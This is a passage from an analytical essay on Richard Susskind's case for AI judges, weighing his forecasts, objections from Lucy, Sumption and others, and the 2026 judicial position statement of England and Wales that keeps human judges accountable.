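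The same is true of a human judge, who can't check the answer either. So the example shows only that better handling of uncertainty doesn't settle who should choose, not that people choose better than machines. Susskind expects machines to administer even family law "differently, but sensitively", with help from software that detects and expresses emotions. But software that recognises the father's distress would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

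Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, rejects the direction of Susskind's thinking altogether. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he considers AI valuable for managing and summarising information but thinks it should never displace "the fundamentally human role of judging". If that role includes choosing between values, Susskind's argument about uncertainty doesn't answer Sumption's objection. The argument is much stronger for the low-value civil claims where Susskind wanted online courts to begin, because many of those depend on what happened.

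### Forecasts, and the human in the loop

Susskind's main forecast in the 2026 edition is that by the early 2030s generative AI in law will be "reliable for most practical purposes", and most systems will no longer need human supervision. He expects that a person checking the machine's work "will more likely diminish than improve performance". The forecast covers legal AI in general and does not include courts appointing AI judges by then, and he thinks criminal law might remain an exception.

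Human checkers can add more errors than they remove. If a system drafts 1,000 answers and gets 40 wrong, a reviewer who corrects 20 of the errors but spoils 40 right answers leaves 60 wrong. A more careful reviewer who corrects the same 20 and spoils only five leaves 25. Whether a reviewer helps therefore depends on how well they can spot the bad drafts, and these get harder to spot as they become rarer and look more like the good ones.

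Someone would have to measure this for each kind of work. Susskind has complained that nobody has a systematic way of comparing legal AI systems, and pointed to how medicines are tested before release, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ's tech adviser as he predicts AI future*. The calculation also assumes that every answer is right or wrong, which is doubtful in a case like the mother's.

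Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to keep supervising AI, and wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*). This might produce more of the careful kind of reviewer. It would not help if AI systems became better than even the best-trained humans at finding the systems' mistakes, which is roughly what Susskind expects.

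Susskind's predicted dates for AI's transformation of the law have changed very little. When he stepped down as adviser to the senior judiciary after 25 years, he said that AI could turn the legal world "on its head" by 2030. His March 2025 article in *The Times* was headlined "Artificial Intelligence could replace traditional lawyers by 2035", which LexisNexis' *Legal AI won't replace you. Poor judgement will* (2025) called "mostly nonsense". In June 2025 he told the American Arbitration Association that he expected entirely reliable systems by 2030, but thought that lawyers and courts would adopt them more slowly and that the real transformation would come in the 2030s. His 2026 forecast of the early 2030s is, if anything, slightly later.

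### What changed between 2019 and 2026

| Year | Who decides | Which cases | How confident he was | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Human judges online; perhaps machines later | Low-value civil claims first | Firm about online judging; AI decisions only worth debating | Machine decisions with reasons within a couple of decades |
| 2020 | A predictive system, if the parties accept its prediction as binding | Backlogged cases, such as those in Brazil, predicted with perhaps 95% confidence | "A possibility worth exploring" | "At some point" |
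| 2025 | An AI-based service from the state or the market, alongside judges in the medium term | Clearest for people with no usable legal help | "Yes", machines can provide the determinations | The 2030s, for law generally |
| 2026 | Mostly unsupervised AI, in a forecast about legal work generally | Most legal work, with criminal law a possible exception | The objection from judgement "falls away" | Early 2030s |

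The clearest change is that Susskind became more confident about machine decisions. Over five or six years, during which generative AI arrived, he went from finding them worth discussing to saying that machines can provide what people need from a court, and then to dismissing the best-known objection.

His framing changed more gradually, and the main idea was already in his 2020 remarks on the "AI fallacy". In *How to Think About AI* (2025), he turned that reply to lawyers into a general way of thinking about AI, and in the interview he used it to replace the question about judges. His conclusion about courts changed least. In 2020 he had described machines making binding decisions, and in 2025 he still saw AI services as a complement to judges and pointed readers to a blueprint whose final stage is human judges.

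Over the same years he became more alarmed about AI. In the 2025 book he describes himself as "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared" by its problems, and calls saving humanity "with and from AI" the defining challenge of the age. Legal Talk Network introduced an interview about the book by describing him as an early enthusiast who now feared that AI might sideline humanity. In 2026 he wrote that people are "comprehensively ill-prepared" for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as systems that appear as capable as humans at every task requiring our full range of cognitive skills. beck-aktuell reports that he thinks society should prepare for it to arrive within about a decade.

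Susskind's confidence in AI judges and his alarm about AI have the same source, because AI that can settle disputes without supervision is also powerful enough to worry about. They are harder to reconcile as advice. If people should fear being sidelined by AI, courts are a strange place to start replacing them, and that would be true even if AI judges made few errors.

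## Would a decision by a machine be legitimate and transparent?

A common objection to AI judges is that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answer. Susskind replied, speaking to the American Arbitration Association, that human judges don't know what happens in their own brains when they reach a conclusion either, and that they publish "ostensible reasons", which may not be the actual ones. He argued that people should therefore not expect more from machines than they already get from humans. Bridget McCormack, who had reviewed the decisions of about a thousand judicial officers over ten years in Michigan, agreed, saying she could not explain some of their conclusions.

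Susskind is probably right that judges' published reasons don't always describe how they reached their decisions. The federal judges whose decisions followed their sympathy for a war crimes defendant are unlikely to have given sympathy as the reason. But published reasons are useful even then. Suppose a judge orders the builder to refund £2,000 because the contract promised a level patio and photographs from the first week show a slope. If the builder rereads the contract and finds no such promise, he can appeal. The appeal court will look at the contract and won't need to know whether the judge disliked him. Having to write reasons also restrains a judge who does dislike him, because she needs a legal ground that other judges would accept, and sometimes there isn't one. If a higher court gives the reasons, lower courts must follow them in similar cases, and other builders learn what to put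 in their contracts.

Lucy calls this judges "showing their work", and counts transparency among five virtues of adjudication, along with predictability, rationality, impartiality and legitimacy. In 2023 he thought that neural networks could not provide publicly stated, explicable decisions, but language models now write them fluently. In an appeal, a machine's reasons could work about as well as a judge's, since the builder can check the contract whoever wrote the decision. Appeals have never required access to a judge's private thinking, so they need not require access to a machine's internal workings. This is a better argument than the one Susskind gives.

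It is less clear whether a machine's reasons would bind it in later cases. If a judge writes that early photographs outweigh later ones, lawyers can hold her to that next month. A language model might write equally persuasive reasons for the opposite result, and neither set of reasons might affect its next decision. However, a court could test for this by running the same case again with different photographs, to see whether they really decided the result, and then again with only the builder's name changed. It couldn't test a judge this way because she would remember the first hearing.

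Some judges are unconvinced. One told Village Magazine, an Irish publication, that when AI explains a decision it "isn't really undertaking that process". Susskind's reply most directly addresses this objection. Another judge described how judges meet after a case to discuss what they think and why. This is harder to replace because colleagues can catch a mistake before it becomes a judgment, while several copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

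These arguments don't support Susskind's boldest proposal, a machine that would predict the outcome and give no reasons. A landlord who lost on a 95% prediction could only say that he was one of the five in a hundred whom a judge would have ruled for, and he couldn't show it. The prediction would also give later courts no rule to follow. If people can fairly demand ostensible reasons from a judge, they can demand them from a machine too, and a bare prediction doesn't provide them.

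### Hard cases

Lucy attacks what he calls "technological evangelism", the view that AI will make the law certain, leaving courts almost nothing to decide, and will eliminate judicial bias. He names Susskind as one of two "moderate instances", alongside the American law professor Eugene Volokh. The description fits Susskind only loosely, because he expects machines to handle uncertainty in the law rather than remove it. The boldest claims come from other writers, such as Benjamin Alarie, who predicts a "legal singularity" in which the law is functionally complete.

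Lucy replies to the evangelists that hard cases keep arising because new legal questions do. Sometimes no rule clearly applies, as when the House of Lords had to decide in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the final user of its product. Sometimes two rules conflict. In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to choose between giving effect to a valid will and stopping an heir from profiting by murdering the man who made it. In other cases judges agree on the rule but not on what it means, or find every available answer morally troubling. Judges who know the same law can weigh the arguments differently, which is why some of them dissent. Lucy considers such disagreement an unavoidable part of judging that more data would not remove.

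One of Susskind's examples shows what a binding prediction could do to the law. In 1951 the Court of Appeal held that, outside a contract, people who carelessly gave false information owed no duty to someone who relied on it and lost money. In 1963 the House of Lords accepted in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* that such a duty could exist. A system trained on the cases up to 1962 would have predicted, with high probability, that there was no duty. The prediction would have passed Susskind's 95% threshold because the law looked settled. A trial judge in 1962 was bound by the earlier decision and would have given the same answer, so the machine would have done little harm at that level, but it would have done a great deal if nobody could appeal to judges with the power to change the rule.

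Lucy deliberately limits his argument to appeals. The patio claim is neither a hard case nor an easy one in his sense, because the parties disagree about the facts. His argument therefore does not cover most of the work that Susskind wanted to give online courts.

Lucy's more general complaint is that machine decisions might not be adjudication at all. Susskind could readily accept this, since he asks people to look at the outcome and ignore the process. Lucy replies that an explanation of a social practice has to start from what its participants think they are doing. A critic may conclude that the participants are deceived, as Marxists and psychoanalysts often do, but only after taking the participants' account seriously. Lucy says the evangelists skip this step. In his later remark about ostensible reasons, Susskind does at least claim that judges misdescribe their own work, but to rely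 on that claim he would need evidence of how often the published reasons differ from the real ones.

### Better than nothing

Susskind's claim that AI will be better than nothing is about people whose legal needs go unmet. In the American Arbitration Association interview, McCormack told him that 92% of Americans can't get any help with their legal problems, and that most people in Michigan's three to four million cases a year had to handle civil disputes without a lawyer.

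The tenant whose landlord kept her £600 deposit would be better off with a leaflet, a form that catches her mistakes, a case officer who calls the landlord, or a human judge who reads her papers online than with no help at all. Comparing each of these with nothing cannot show which she should have. An AI judge has to be better than the best of these alternatives, and the cheaper ones may resolve most disputes before they need a judge. Most cases in British Columbia's tribunal end before the last tier, and for the rest the alternative to an AI judge is a human one.

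The comparison also leaves out the landlord. The tenant may have had no service before, but he was assured that a judge would consider the case before anyone ordered him to pay. If the machine wrongly orders him to pay, he is worse off than before. Often the person without help is the one being sued. Cheap, fast decisions would make it easier for a company to pursue thousands of small debts, and a debtor who can't afford a lawyer might prefer the old delays.

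People without lawyers can now also turn to AI for advice. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney while Master of the Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) said that every litigant puts their problem to Claude, ChatGPT or a similar system before they think of consulting a lawyer. That is surely an exaggeration, but his colleagues find that many of the AI-written documents they get from people without lawyers are better than such documents used to be. Vos also said that more people are bringing cases. If advice is becoming plentiful while claims multiply, courts will increasingly be short of people to decide those claims.

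This supports Susskind's argument, because better advice alone won't clear a backlog of claims. But people in the backlog do have access to a court, even if it is slow, so their need is poorly met rather than unmet. Susskind says he tried to weigh online and human methods against each other in *Online Courts*, but that book is mainly about human judges working online. Its argument that people shouldn't have to travel to a courtroom doesn't show that they should give up human judges.

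### Does it matter that the judge is human?

Something has intrinsic value if it matters for its own sake, and instrumental value if it matters for what it brings about. Susskind thinks professionals confuse the two when they focus on process. Rose reports that in September 2026 he allowed that criminal law might be an exception, but only because society may regard human involvement there as "intrinsically important". He did not exempt family law.

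The reasons for the exception seem to apply beyond criminal law. If it depends on how serious the consequences are, it should also cover a family court's decision to remove a child permanently from its parents, which is more serious than a speeding conviction. If it depends on public condemnation, which was Susskind's reason for keeping serious crime out of online courts, it should also cover a civil judgment that a company director committed fraud, since that condemns him too. Re and Solow-Niederman, who study how AI could change the values of a legal system, group appeals with criminal justice as areas where people often put discretionary moral judgement first.

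In one of Lucy's hard cases, the Court of Appeal had to decide in 2000 whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins in an operation that would save one and kill the other. Although it was a civil case, few criminal trials give people a better reason to want a human to answer for the decision.

Susskind could say that society is free to keep human judges for criminal cases even if philosophers find the exception untidy, since his wording refers to what society regards as important. But then the width of the exception would depend on public opinion, and people may want human judges in many other cases. He could add that opinion will change, since he suspects that today's children and grandchildren will be less troubled by machines. Re and Solow-Niederman give a reason to expect this, arguing that AI adjudication will itself encourage a turn towards "codified justice", which favours standard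 rules over discretion. If so, the grandchildren's approval would be partly a result of living with machines, and therefore weak evidence that adopting them was right.

Susskind leaves open whether a system with no sense of justice can deliver a just outcome. In the deposit case it surely can, in one sense. If the landlord owes the tenant £600, an order to pay it is the right result whoever makes it. Yet if a judge reached that result by tossing a coin, the landlord could still complain that nobody had considered his side. A machine that reads his evidence treats him better than that judge does. The case of the mother who wants to move abroad with her son is harder, because nobody can check the result against a known right answer. Calling that outcome just seems to mean, at least in part, that someone fit to make the choice weighed both parents' losses fairly. A system with no sense of justice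 might choose the same outcome without being fit to choose.

Lord Sumption thinks empathy is part of that fitness. In the June 2026 article quoted by Scottish Legal News, he writes that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that a judge's "moral and emotional response" is important. Empathy could help a judge understand what the father would lose. But it may also have led the federal judges to favour a sympathetic defendant over precedent, so Sumption needs to explain when judges should resist it.

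He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human. This seems to depend on the dispute. Vos says eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. But the loser usually risks only the price of a purchase, and eBay cannot send anyone to prison or take away their child.

Morison and Harkens (2019) object for a different reason. They regard law as an essentially social activity and doubt that algorithms could ever fully reproduce judging, however well they calculate. They argue that legal practice includes social conflicts that such tools can't resolve, including conflicts about the tools themselves. Suppose small builders complain that an AI judge gives too little weight to their photographs when the other side can afford a surveyor. The AI judge cannot credibly hear a complaint about its own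 fairness, so some human institution has to.

That would stop machines from taking over the courts completely, but not from deciding patio claims. In the later *When should a computer decide?*, Morison and McInerney (2024) accept that machines may safely make some routine decisions but insist that they clearly cannot make others. Susskind could agree with most of this. Morison and Harkens also warn against assuming that semi-automated justice, in which a human uses the machine's output, avoids the problems of full automation.

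### What the judges of England and Wales have decided

The judiciary of England and Wales has chosen to keep a human in charge. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose quotes the statement's rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains "fully accountable".

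The courts have so far tested AI on tasks such as summarising documents, transcribing, redacting and building chronologies. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. A steering group under the lead judge for AI assesses new products and uses before they go ahead.

The statement rules out, for now, the binding machine decisions Susskind describes in these courts, and makes a named person answerable for every order. It does not cover private arbitration, where the parties can agree to something else. It also relies on human checking, but Susskind expects that by the early 2030s such checking will make most legal AI perform worse. The judiciary says it will keep its approach under review.

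Two months earlier, Vos had been more open to machine decisions than this policy might suggest. He warned against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from humans, much as Susskind does. He thought AI would inevitably become the judicial decision-maker in some fields in some places, perhaps starting with the calculation of personal injury damages or the valuation of shares in a company dispute. He also thought people would quite likely come to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance because it would be cheaper.

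Vos's condition was that both parties give fully informed consent. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledged that some people disagree. Even if he is wrong, he said, only legislation could remove the right to a human decision, which is "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement" in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases. Legislators would also have to decide whether to keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would always guarantee effective access to a human judge. A machine decision followed by a human appeal might satisfy them, but the appeal would be worth little if the machine gave no reasons.

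Susskind's offer to litigants in Brazil also depended on consent. But Vos imagines litigants choosing between a machine's decision in minutes, at little or no cost, and a judge's decision after months or years. A tenant who needs her £600 to rent somewhere else is hardly free to wait. The state that asks for her consent also decides how many judges to pay for. Her consent would mean more if she could get a human decision within a few weeks.

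Vos found it hardest to distinguish decisions that a machine makes from those it only assists. He predicted that pressure of time and money will lead a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations to approve them. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, while spending one minute on each would take about two working days. At the faster pace, the machine would effectively be making the decisions, even though the judge approved each one.

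The position statement forbids this, but even a permitted summary can influence a judge who has no time to read the file. A court could publish how often its judges depart from the AI's output. If they almost never did, the AI might be excellent, or the judges might have stopped reading the files. The court would have to give a sample of the original files to other judges to find out which.
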